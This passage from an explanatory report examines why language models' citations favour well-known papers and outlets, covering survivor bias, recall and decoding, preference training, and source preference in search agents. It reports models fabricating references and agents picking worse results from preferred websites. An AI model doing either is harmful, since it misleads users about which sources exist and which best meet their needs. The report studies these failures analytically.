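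The study of 10,000 papers has the best control. When GPT-4o produced 12 real references for a paper with 30, for example, Algaba and colleagues compared those 12 with the 12 most cited references in the human list. GPT-4o's references still had higher median citation counts, and the difference was statistically significant in 14 of the 19 fields, all except history, philosophy, geography, geology and medicine.

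This is a severe test. In the earlier example, the model with no preference ended up with 55 real references, 82 per cent of them famous. If the human list also has 50 famous and 50 obscure papers, its 55 most cited references include all 50 famous ones, or 91 per cent. A model with no preference should therefore come out below the human list. GPT-4o came out above it in most fields, so the loss of obscure references cannot be the whole explanation. For the same reason, GPT-4o may still have the preference in medicine and history, where the difference was not significant.

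Liu and colleagues also repeated their analysis on only the 12,556 passages for which the human authors and all six models had each supplied at least one reference that matched a database record. The gap remained. This rules out the possibility that the gap arose simply because the references came from different passages, but it does not solve the survivor problem. Suppose that each passage needs one reference, and that the model and the human author independently choose famous papers half the time. If we keep only the passages where the model's reference is real, 82 per cent of its references will be famous, compared with 50 per cent of the human ones, because this restriction favours passages where the model chose a famous paper.

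DeepSeek-V3.2 had the widest gap of the models compared, although it lost few references, with 82 per cent matching the database compared with 87 per cent of the human references. If dropouts were the main cause of the gap, the models that fabricate the most would probably have the widest gaps.

Naser's ten models do not follow that pattern either:

| Model | References written | Real references | Median citations of real references |
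|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 89% | 1,036 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 77% | 1,132 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 71% | 668 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 67% | 630 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 55% | 743 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 53% | 359 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 52% | 731 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 51% | 743 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 51% | 675 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 43% | 362 |

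The two GPT-5 models fabricated relatively little, yet their real references were the most cited. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated the most, and its real references were among the least cited. However, the GPT-5 models also wrote at most about half as many references as the others. They may have left out works they could not reproduce reliably. If so, obscure papers would be missing from their lists, and the fabrication rate would not reflect the omission.

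Some of the failed references can be traced to real works. Liu and colleagues had another model search the web for 100 of GPT-5.1's unmatched titles. It found that 51 were real works with inaccurate titles and 21 were real works that the database search had missed. The other 28 were complete fabrications. Including the citation counts of the 72 real works would give a much better picture of what GPT-5.1 cites. This would help less with Claude 3.5 Haiku, for which only 27 of 100 unmatched titles corresponded to a real work. Another solution is to give the model a set of papers to choose from, as *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) does with real papers under invented author names.

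Together, the controls suggest that dropouts inflate the gap but don't create all of it. They do not establish where the rest comes from. For example, a model might start a reference to an obscure paper and drift, token by token, into a famous one. The finished reference would be real, and it would be counted as a preference for fame in the comparison with the most cited human references, even though the model had never compared the two papers.

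### Short titles, small teams and few self-citations

Models' references differ from human ones in other ways, some of which also look like effects of recall. In the machine-learning papers, the median title had 58 characters in GPT-4's references and 62 in the human ones. GPT-4's real references had the shortest titles, while its made-up titles were closer in length to the human ones. GPT-4o's references also tended to have shorter titles across the 19 fields. Algaba and colleagues point out that longer phrases are harder to learn and to reproduce without error, so the references a model recalls correctly should have shorter titles even if it doesn't favour short titles.

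The works that models cite also tend to have fewer authors than those people cite. GPT-4o's real references concentrated on works by one to three people, while the human references were mostly to works by two to six. Liu and colleagues found the largest difference in passing mentions of earlier work, where the models cited teams 0.30 to 0.61 times the size of those that people cited. People often use such mentions to refer to benchmarks and other projects with very long author lists.

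The evidence on age is less consistent:

- GPT-4's references for the machine-learning papers were older than the human ones.
- GPT-4o's references for the 10,000 papers were more recent overall, but the fabricated ones caused this. Its real references had the same median year as the human ones.
- In Liu and colleagues' study, the models' contrasting citations went to works 1.6 to 3.3 years older than those that people chose.

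These results are easier to reconcile if we separate real references from fabricated ones. A model can easily put a recent date on an invented paper, but recalling real recent papers is harder because there has been less time for mentions of them to build up in the training text. Algaba and colleagues found that the share of GPT-4o's references that existed fell sharply for recent publication years. A user who asks for the latest work may therefore get either older papers or papers that don't exist.

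Models rarely cite work by a paper's own authors or their collaborators. In every field, GPT-4o cited the authors' earlier work less often than the authors did. Liu and colleagues traced links between co-authors and found that 7 to 10 per cent of human citations went to the authors themselves or their direct collaborators, compared with 0.5 to 1.6 per cent of the models' citations. The analysis covered only about a quarter of the human citations, because the rest had no traceable connection in the co-author network.

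Even if people cite their own lesser-known papers out of habit or self-interest, this would not lower the human average enough to explain the gap in citation counts. If 10 per cent of the human references were to colleagues' papers with no citations, removing them would raise an ordinary average by only 11 per cent, while the gap for GPT-5.1 was more than threefold.

### Do the references fit the topic?

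GPT-4o's references match the subject of the paper they are for, so its high citation counts don't come from naming the same few famous papers every time. Algaba and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. They compared the title of each reference with the title and abstract of the paper it was for. GPT-4o's references were about as close to the paper as the human references, and much closer than references taken from another paper in the same field.

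This does not mean that GPT-4o chose references as well as the authors did. Its fabricated references scored slightly higher than its real ones, presumably because a model can invent a title to suit an abstract, while a real title was written for other reasons. The score can therefore show whether a reference is on topic, but not whether it is useful. Fewer than 9 per cent of GPT-4o's real references appeared in the paper's own reference list. The others may have been reasonable alternatives, or famous papers on the right topic that didn't support the authors' point.

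Citation links provide a second check that doesn't depend on the wording of titles. Algaba and colleagues mapped which references cited one another and found that GPT-4o's lists formed networks much like the human ones, and unlike random selections from the same field. Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, repeated the comparison on the same 10,000 papers with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that the models' lists resemble human ones in their citation links, but that software can still tell them apart by their content. The models therefore favour well-known work mainly when choosing among papers on the same topic.

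### Which models does this cover?

The most detailed controls for the survivor problem apply to GPT-4 (2023), GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024). Naser and Liu and colleagues tested later models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from late 2025, but none of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

There is also no steady trend to extrapolate from. In Naser's audit, the median citation count rose from 743 for GPT-4o-mini to 1,036 for GPT-5-mini, but fell from 743 for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 362 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If more capable models lose fewer obscure references, the survivor problem should at least shrink.

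## Why does repetition in training text make a source more likely to be cited?

Repetition makes a reference easier for a model to reproduce, so well-known papers come out correctly more often than obscure ones. But a model's citations can also favour well-known papers more heavily than its training text does. A paper with 60 per cent of the mentions on its topic might get 80 or even 100 per cent of the model's citations. This can happen even when the model can reproduce every candidate reference perfectly, so better recall can't be the whole reason. The imbalance also depends on how the software picks from the model's probabilities and on the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

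### Repetition and recall

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues linked repetition to the recall of facts in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). They took trivia questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were ten such documents, and over 55 per cent when there were 10,000. When the subject and answer seldom appeared together, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them did not predict accuracy. If references work the same way, mentions of an author do little to make a model cite a paper unless they appear with its title.

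People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell most on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The second model was trained on about 30 per cent less text, which may account for a little of the drop, but the result is still good evidence that repetition improves recall.

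Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, applied the idea to references generated by GPT-4.1. OpenAI has not published the model's training text, so Niimi used each paper's citation count to estimate how often the model had seen it in training. The prompt asked for five recent papers on each of twenty computer-science topics and told the model to leave a field blank if unsure. Niimi checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but contained errors, and 17 were fabricated.

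For the real papers, Niimi used an embedding model to score how closely each generated reference resembled the true one, with 1 as a near-perfect match. Across 81 of the 83 real references, this score had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count. The fitted line was

similarity ≈ 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations),

so ten times as many citations add about 0.20 to the score. Going from 10 to 100 citations helps as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

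Niimi also reports two thresholds. The first, at about 90 citations, is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve fitted to the scores. Around this point, the model starts to shift from piecing together plausible references to recalling specific ones. The second is about 1,200 citations, beyond which Niimi describes recall as nearly verbatim. This figure is less secure because it does not come from the curve. Niimi saw a cluster of nearly perfect scores on the plot and used the citation count of its least-cited paper, which was 1,248. On the fitted curve, a paper with that many citations would be only about 80 per cent of the way from the lowest score to the highest.

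In this sample, near-verbatim recall became possible at roughly 1,200 citations, but it was not guaranteed even for papers with far more. For example, GPT-4.1 gave the wrong year, journal and page numbers for a paper with 12,218 citations.

Another of Niimi's comparisons is weaker than it looks. References above the median of 818 citations averaged 1.245 out of 2 for accuracy, compared with 0.725 for those below it. The arithmetic works only if these averages include the 17 fabricated references, which have no citations and so presumably fell into the lower group. Without them, the lower group would average about 1.09, and most of the difference would disappear. The correlation of 0.75 avoids this problem because it covers only real papers.

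### Which parts of a reference does a model learn first?

A model can reproduce some parts of a reference more reliably than others. Among the 68 partly correct references, titles and first authors became more accurate as citation counts rose, starting from fairly low counts. Co-authors and journal names were mostly wrong until about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for highly cited papers. Niimi's explanation is that people mention titles and first authors in many kinds of writing, including blog posts and online discussions, but seldom give volume and page numbers outside reference lists.

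The exception was the year, whose accuracy had almost no correlation with citation count (0.04). Niimi suggests that the model guesses the year from when research on the topic was most active. A simpler explanation is the prompt, in which Niimi requested recent papers and included a sample entry dated 2023. All four flawed references that Niimi prints beside the originals are dated 2023, although the real papers date from 2020 to 2022. GPT-4.1 may have been able to give some of the correct dates but followed the prompt instead.

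Partial knowledge of this kind can lead to a fabricated reference made from real parts. Niimi gives an example from marketing, where RFM analysis ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. When asked for recent papers on it, GPT-4.1 cited a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". It placed the article in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*, volume 12, issue 1, pages 1–10. No such article exists, but several of its parts do:

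- Chitturi and Raghunathan are marketing researchers who published together in 2007, on how the emotions that products evoke affect people's preferences. GPT-4.1 gave both of them the wrong initials.
- The title starts like that of a real 2005 paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee, "RFM and CLV: Using Iso-Value Curves for Customer Base Analysis".
- The journal is real too, and published an article by Richard Webber on the history of direct marketing in 2013.

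The rest of the title and the numbers appear to be invented. Writing one token at a time would explain the error in the title. After "RFM and CLV: Using", the correct continuation is the unusual phrase "iso-value curves". A model whose training text included this paper only a few times might well give a higher probability to "customer data", a common phrase in marketing. Once the model has written those words, it can no longer produce the correct title, and it becomes likely to name a journal of data and digital marketing. This is a reconstruction, since Niimi did not record the model's probabilities.

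Frequent repetition does not always prevent such mixtures, because a well-known paper can still be hard to reproduce if other well-known papers resemble it. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative Adversarial Nets" in 2014 and "Generative Adversarial Networks" in 2020, and other researchers have written surveys with similar titles. GPT-4.1 produced "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which it credited to Goodfellow and colleagues and dated 2023. Niimi matched this to the 2020 article, which has 19,612 citations.

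Niimi's sample is small and covers one model and one discipline, so the thresholds may not apply elsewhere. Citation counts also measure exposure imperfectly. Niimi collected them in October 2025, more than a year after GPT-4.1's training data ended, so some of the citations could not have been in that data. Studies that count exposure directly give little reason to expect a universal threshold. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, the threshold that best separated facts a model recalled from facts it did not was 108 documents for English, 12 for Spanish and 3,485 for Arabic. Spanish facts may need fewer documents because the model can draw on what it learned in English.

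### Well-known and less well-known topics

Exposure also varies between topics. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on three mental disorders: major depression, which they chose as the best known and most studied, binge eating disorder as intermediate, and body dysmorphic disorder as the least known. For each disorder, they asked for a general overview and a specialised review of digital treatments, each with at least twenty citations.

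| Disorder | Fabricated references | Real references with no errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Major depression | 4 of 68 (6%) | 41 of 64 (64%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 17 of 60 (28%) | 26 of 43 (60%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 14 of 48 (29%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |

GPT-4o clearly did best on depression. It fabricated references equally often for the other two topics, but made many more errors in the real references it gave for body dysmorphic disorder.

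Narrower questions did not consistently make fabrication worse. For binge eating disorder, the share of fabricated citations rose from 17 per cent in the general review to 46 per cent in the specialised one. For body dysmorphic disorder, it was 32 per cent in the general review and 24 per cent in the specialised one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The main weakness is that Linardon and colleagues had only one review for each combination of disorder and type. The 176 references therefore come from six texts, and references within the same text are not independent. The amount of available literature may also matter. More than 100 clinical trials have tested digital treatments for depression, compared with about a dozen for binge eating disorder and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. A model that has to find twenty citations on a topic with a dozen trials may invent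 some because too few exist, even if it has learned the existing ones well.

Both studies measure whether a model completes a reference correctly once it has started writing it. Differences in this accuracy are one reason famous papers dominate verified references, as in the survivor problem. Neither study shows which paper a model will choose when it could reproduce several equally well.

### How decoding widens a lead

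Suppose a model has learned three papers on a topic perfectly, and they account for 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the citations on that topic in its training text. A model that predicts this text well will give them probabilities close to those shares. If the software samples at random from those probabilities and 100 users each ask for one paper, about 60 will get the first, 30 the second and 10 the third. The best-known paper is cited most often, but its share is about the same as in the training text.

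Decoding is the step that turns the model's probabilities into text, and it can change these proportions. Many systems have a setting called temperature, T, which changes each probability pᵢ to

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Greedy decoding goes further and always takes the most probable option.

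| Setting | Best-known paper | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Temperature 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With greedy decoding, the model never cites the second or third paper, although it has learned about them as well as the first. The information it has learned is the same in every row of the table.

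The table treats each paper as a single choice, but real software applies these settings to one token at a time. This can favour authors who have written several well-known papers. In another invented example, paper A has 40 per cent of the citations, B has 35 and C has 25, and the same person is first author of B and C. That person's name has a 60 per cent probability at the start of the reference, so greedy decoding picks it over the first author of A. It then picks B over C, so the model cites B every time, even though A is the most cited.

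The effect of amplification also depends on how many references the user wants. If a topic has only three candidate papers, someone who asks for three will probably get all of them, since a list rarely repeats an item. Amplification therefore matters most when there are many more candidates than places on the list.

### How raters' preferences sharpen the output

After learning to predict text, most chatbots are trained further on people's preferences. In a common version, raters compare or score answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted ratings, with a penalty to keep it from drifting too far from the base model, the version that existed before this stage.

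Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that training on human ratings narrows a model's output because raters prefer typical text. They expect raters to have this preference partly because of the availability heuristic and the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things they have met often. If this is right, a model could acquire something like a human availability bias from the people who rated its answers.

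They write the reward for answer y to request x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and π_ref is the probability that the base model gives it, which serves as a measure of how typical it is. The number α is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text, and ε is noise that is the same for every answer to a request. Training looks for the model π that maximises

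average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL measures how far the model has moved from the base model and β sets the size of the penalty. At the maximum, r − β log(π / π_ref) has the same value for every answer, which means that π is proportional to π_ref × exp(r / β). Substituting the reward turns the typicality term into an extra power of π_ref:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α / β.

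The noise term cancels because it is the same for every answer. If several answers are equally good, only π_ref^γ distinguishes them, and any positive α makes γ greater than 1. Raising π_ref to the power γ has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. When α equals β, γ is 2, and the three papers with shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent again get 78, 20 and 2. If the software also uses a temperature of 0.5, the best-known paper gets 94 per cent and the third less than 0.1 per cent.

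The derivation is sound, but its relevance depends on whether raters prefer typical answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that raters had judged equally correct, and used two base models to measure how typical each answer was. The more typical answer tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, and each standard deviation of difference in typicality raised the odds of the higher rating by 42 to 47 per cent.

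These estimates can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Two equally correct answers may also differ in other ways. If typical answers are clearer, raters may have been rewarding clarity. In four more datasets, raters preferred the more typical answer 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. That comparison did not hold correctness constant, and one of the datasets used ratings from GPT-4 rather than people.

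The argument is also harder to apply to citations because sources are seldom equally good. A model can still favour an obscure source over a famous one if the obscure source's advantage in r_true is large enough. But when γ is 2, that advantage must be twice as large as it would need to be if raters had no preference for typical text. Raters without this preference could still push a model towards famous papers by rewarding only correct references, because models reproduce famous references correctly more often.

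### Does post-training narrow what models say?

Zhang and colleagues tracked the diversity of poems written by Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion weights, at different stages of its training. They measured diversity by how much the poems' embeddings differed, with 100 per cent as the maximum. Diversity fell from 45.4 per cent in the base model to 20.8 per cent after training on example answers and 10.8 per cent after training on preferences. Most of the drop came before preference training, so raters' preference for typical text cannot be the only cause.

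Questions with many correct answers more closely resemble choosing a source to cite. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly asked models to name a US state, they kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas. Across forty questions with at least twenty correct answers each, 100 separate requests produced on average about 10 per cent of the correct answers. When the prompt asked for twenty answers at a time, the same total of 100 answers covered 64 per cent. Asking for a probability with each answer, the technique *Verbalized Sampling* is named after, raised coverage to 67 per cent.

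Most of the improvement thus came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that asking for probabilities worked about as well as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse. This suggests that asking for one key paper will produce more concentrated citations than asking the same model for twenty on the same topic. However, none of these experiments tested references, which are much harder to reproduce than state names.

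When Zhang and colleagues asked for every state with its probability, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 gave figures close to how often each state appeared in a collection of about 900 million web documents, so the models had retained the less common answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a more extreme mismatch between the probabilities models can describe and the answers they give. On prompts where the answers should have been evenly spread, models gave the same option more than 94 per cent of the time. On some prompts, one option was more than a million times as probable as the other, and even a temperature of 2 would leave odds of about 1,000 to one. The paper attributes the problem to the training that teaches models to follow instructions.

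Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, does not always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models start out too varied and others too narrow, and that training on example answers can bring both closer to the right level of diversity. There is stronger evidence that training on preferences narrows output. How much this affects citations is unknown, and finding out would require comparing the references from a base model with those from the chatbot built on it.

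### A news recommender that repeated itself

Data from a news site let us compare what a model saw repeatedly with what it later wrote. In *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, Ishihara (2026) used about 20 million reading sessions from Nikkei Online, a Japanese subscription news service. Ishihara trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on the titles readers opened in each session, teaching it to write the title of the next article. The model had no list of articles to choose from, so it had to produce each title from its weights, much as a model does when it cites from memory.

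Ishihara then gave the model 193,815 different titles and used greedy decoding to generate one continuation for each. The baseline for each title was the article that readers had most often opened next. These baseline articles had 101,026 distinct titles, but the model generated only 20,689. Some of those were garbled, so it recommended even fewer real articles.

The rest of the collapse must come from how the model's probabilities differed from what readers did, or from greedy decoding choosing one token at a time. Always choosing the most likely title would not cause it, because each reference title was already the most frequent successor to its prompt. A model that had learned the readers' behaviour perfectly and always gave the most likely next title would have produced all 101,026.

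One likely reason is that the model rarely learned which article followed which. Only 2,461 of the titles it produced, or 1.3 per cent, matched the reference exactly. A model that has not learned the specific answer may fall back on a title that was common across many sessions. Suppose it gives such a title a probability of 5 per cent after every prompt, and the correct title 4 per cent. Random sampling would produce the common title one time in twenty, but greedy decoding would produce it every time.

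The model's most striking output, a garbled title, fits this explanation. The model wrote it 25,840 times, in 13 per cent of all its answers. The title began like a real headline about whether our decisions are our own, but ended in a nonsense word. The model gave it in response to prompts as unrelated as a story about Chinese New Year travel and one about job losses at Twitter. Yet the real article had been the second one opened in only 3,103 of the 20 million sessions, so its popularity alone can't explain why the model wrote the garbled title so often.

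Ishihara proposes that popular titles are repeated more in training, that the model memorises them better, and that it then writes them in response to more prompts. Two sets of correlations support this:

- The more often a title had been the second article in a session, the more closely the model reproduced it. The correlation was 0.30 when measured by matching opening characters and 0.33 when measured by overall similarity.
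- The more closely the model reproduced a title, the more often it wrote it. Here the correlations were 0.20 and 0.31.

These are modest, each accounting for between 4 and 11 per cent of the variation. The second pair is also hard to interpret because both measurements come from the same outputs. If the model writes a title after almost everything, that title will sometimes match the reference by luck, particularly if it is popular with readers.

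To test the role of repetition, Ishihara trained another copy of the model on sessions chosen so that no title appeared twice as the article to predict.

| | Reference titles | Original model | Model without repeated targets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Distinct titles | 101,026 | 20,689 | 39,479 |
| Concentration (higher means more unequal) | 0.900 | 0.907 | 0.890 |
| Similarity in meaning between titles | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
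| Exact matches with the reference | – | 2,461 | 81 |

When trained without repeated targets, the model wrote nearly twice as many distinct titles, as one would expect if repetition causes the collapse. But the titles were more alike in meaning, and the model almost never predicted the right article. Removing the repeats also cut the training data to about a hundredth of its original size, and a model trained on so little data would memorise less anyway. Separating the two effects would require a third model, trained on an equally small random sample with the repeats left in. Ishihara could not train one because the original logs were no longer available.

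## When real sources are shown, does a familiar name sway the choice?

The name on a source often sways a model's choice, even when the prompt supplies every candidate and the model need not recall any. Several experiments that held the content fixed found that models favour some items because of the outlet, journal or website named on them, an effect called source preference. Familiarity alone explains this poorly, because models avoid some of the best-known names on the internet, and they can strongly favour a journal on one topic but pass it over on another.

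### One paper, two journals

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested twelve models from six developers, most of them small, such as GPT-4.1-Mini and Llama-3.1-8B. To compare journals, they took recent preprints and had ChatGPT paraphrase each title and abstract twice. They put a different journal or conference name on each version and asked the model which one belonged on the reading list for a university seminar. The fifty names were ten leading venues from each of five fields, according to a Google Scholar measure of recent citations. Each pair of names appeared equally often, so a model that ignored the names would pick each one about half the time.

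The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96 per cent of its comparisons for papers on health and medicine, but only 19 per cent for papers on computer vision. Likewise, models preferred a leading computational linguistics conference for papers on language and a leading computer vision conference for papers on images, so they were not simply picking the most famous name. Some results are harder to defend. For papers on computational linguistics, *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, ranked above a specialist workshop on machine translation. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models may have favoured prestige or been unfamiliar with some venues.

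The two versions of each paper had the same content, so choosing by name couldn't lead to a worse paper. When two papers are equally good, it may even be right to pick the one from the journal that suits the topic. These comparisons therefore can't show whether models substitute a familiar name for a judgement about the paper.

Asking a model outright which journals it prefers exaggerates the effect. When GPT-4.1-Mini was given only the names of venues and had to say which published better research, the standard deviation of the fifty venues' win rates was 29.5 percentage points. This is almost a perfectly strict ranking, in which the higher-ranked venue would always win and the standard deviation would be between 29 and 30 points. When the model chose between papers, the standard deviation fell to 13.7 points.

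Khan and colleagues also report that larger models have stronger preferences, perhaps because they learn more from the same training text. This mostly holds for news outlets but is less clear for research, where the standard deviation was 16.2 for the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model and only 7.7 for the 7-billion-weight one.

Their second experiment used real news from AllSides, a website that shows how different outlets cover the same event. The dataset had 3,855 events, with one article each from the left, centre and right. The researchers asked each model to act as an editor and choose the best article by journalistic standards. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and when the researchers swapped the outlets' names between articles, the choices shifted with the names. Telling the models to ignore their preconceptions about news sources and judge only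 the article barely reduced the preference and sometimes increased it.

### Does exposure explain the rankings?

Khan and colleagues checked whether the news rankings could be explained by how often training text mentions an outlet together with "journalistic standards", which their prompts asked about. The models' training data is not public, so they counted the documents containing both the outlet's name and the phrase in ten widely used collections of training text, assuming that these overlap with the models' data. The counts did not match the rankings. Fox News appeared with the phrase in many documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it in few and ranked high.

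This is evidence against the simple explanation that an outlet ranks higher the more often it appears in the same document as that phrase. Models may still have learned from what those documents said. A document that accuses an outlet of abandoning journalistic standards counts the same as one that praises it, so an outlet with a high count could have a poor reputation. Writers also praise and criticise outlets in many other words, which the count misses.

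The check also did not test plain exposure, since an outlet could appear constantly in the training text but seldom alongside this phrase. That would require counting every mention of each outlet, preferably for a model whose training text is public.

Other results from the same experiments limit what plain exposure could explain. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had the same total exposure whether the paper was about medicine or computer vision, so total exposure can't account for the fall from 96 to 19 per cent. Mentions of the journal alongside medical topics might explain it.

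Later training also affects the choice. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started from the same base model, so exposure in its training text cannot explain the differences between them. When they chose between political news articles, the standard deviation of the outlets' win rates was 4 points for DeepSeek's version and 19 for Meta's. For research venues, it was 11 points for DeepSeek's version and 7 for Meta's.

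Recognising the name still seems to have some effect on the choice. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80 per cent of comparisons when the prompt gave its name, but in only 53 per cent when the prompt gave its handle on X, @apfactcheck. The handle may have been rare in the training text, or the way the software splits it into tokens may have made it harder for the model to connect it with the organisation.

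### What search agents choose

In real searches, the candidates differ in content as well as in name. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested twelve agents (language models that can take actions such as searching the web), including recent models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They gave the agents 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. For each request, the agent wrote a query, saw the title, web address and a short extract for up to ten results, and could select any number of them as suitable. It could not open the pages.

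Song and colleagues had another model judge which of the user's requirements each result met, without showing it the source. They then paired results from different websites that met the same requirements. They also repeated each choice with the list rotated, until every result had appeared once in every position.

From these comparisons they estimated a rating β for each website and converted it into a preference score,

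τ = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν e^(β/2)),

where the average website has a rating of 0, and ν reflects how often the agent selects both results or neither. If ν is 3, for example, a rating of 0.5 gives a score of about 0.10. This means that the agent selects the website's results 10 percentage points more often than equally suitable results from an average website.

All twelve models preferred some websites and avoided others in each of the three areas. In scholarly search, they largely agreed on which:

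| Website | Share of search results | Preference score, lowest to highest model (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| ACL Anthology (computational linguistics papers) | 2.2% | +16 to +47 |
| PMLR (machine-learning papers) | 1.3% | +16 to +46 |
| arXiv (preprints) | 11.5% | +16 to +34 |
| ScienceDirect (journal articles) | 4.2% | −1 to +18 |
| ResearchGate (researchers' network) | 2.8% | −11 to +19 |
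| Medium (blog posts) | 3.9% | −26 to −5 |
| YouTube | 1.6% | −34 to −10 |
| Reddit | 2.0% | −38 to −21 |

YouTube and Reddit are household names, and PMLR is hardly known outside machine learning, so the models were clearly not choosing by general fame.

Part of this preference is probably just good judgement. The requirements covered things like a paper's topic and methods, but not whether the result was a paper, so a Reddit thread and a preprint about the same method could count as equally suitable even though the user wanted research papers.

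Song and colleagues then tested whether agents would choose a worse result when it came from a website they preferred. They paired results that met the same requirements except for one, which only the better result met, and looked at cases where the agent selected exactly one of the two. When the worse result came from a preferred website and the better one from an avoided website, agents chose the worse result a median of 68 per cent of the time across models and areas, compared with 2 per cent when the websites were swapped. The figure was 19 per cent for pairs of websites that the agents neither clearly preferred nor avoided.

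In scholarly search, the less suitable result won 48 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the model, when it came from the preferred source, and 1 to 9 per cent of the time when the more suitable result did. Not all of these choices were mistakes, because a preprint that misses one requirement may serve the user better than a blog post that meets them all. In most models, avoidance of some sources also affected the choice more than attraction to others, so the large gap doesn't only reflect the appeal of trusted names.

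Swapping the web addresses gives clearer evidence that the name itself matters. For each matched pair, the researchers removed the websites' names from the text and exchanged the addresses. Each result appeared under both addresses and in both positions, with its text unchanged. In scholarly search, all twelve models chose the same text more often under the preferred address, by 8.8 to 21.4 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick, which had the largest difference, chose the result with the preferred address 60.7 per cent of the time and the one with the avoided address 39.3 per cent. A model that ignored the address would have chosen each half the time. The effect was larger in shopping, at 19 to 65 points.

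Hiding the websites' addresses and names in the original search results also weakened the preference. Across eleven models and all three areas, restoring them raised the scores of preferred websites by an average of 5.8 points and lowered the scores of avoided websites by 5.9. For most models, the web address accounted for over 80 per cent of the change.

arXiv hosts both famous and obscure papers, so a preference for arXiv is not a preference for well-known papers. These experiments also did not vary the authors' names. Which research papers models choose when the names are hidden is a separate question.

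*Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) varied the authors' names. It gave four models a paper's title and abstract with a list of works the paper cited, and usually asked for the ten most relevant. Each work on the list had invented authors, either all men or all women. When the list had more works by one sex than the other, GPT-4o chose works under men's names more often than their share of the list would predict. When the numbers were equal, no model showed a significant difference. An author's name can therefore sway the choice of a reference, but because the names were invented, the study can't show whether a famous name has more influence than an unknown one.

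### A shortcut learned in training

Models may prefer certain websites because those websites usually offer better results. Song and colleagues found that websites whose results met more requirements on average also had higher preference scores. In scholarly search, the correlation was 0.68 among the twenty most common websites for each model. If the same pattern held in training, models could have learned to choose by source instead of checking the result.

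A correlation can't establish this, so the researchers created the pattern themselves. They used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, to train three small models to choose between two products. One product met one more requirement than the other, and each carried the name of an invented shop, such as Kelto or Varnis. One of the shops had the better product in 50, 80 or 20 per cent of the pairs, depending on the version of the training data.

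The models then chose between equally suitable products. They had picked each shop about half the time before training, and still did after the 50 per cent version. After the 80 per cent version, in which one shop had usually been better, they chose that shop 70 to 75 per cent of the time. After the 20 per cent version, they chose the same shop only 25 to 29 per cent of the time.

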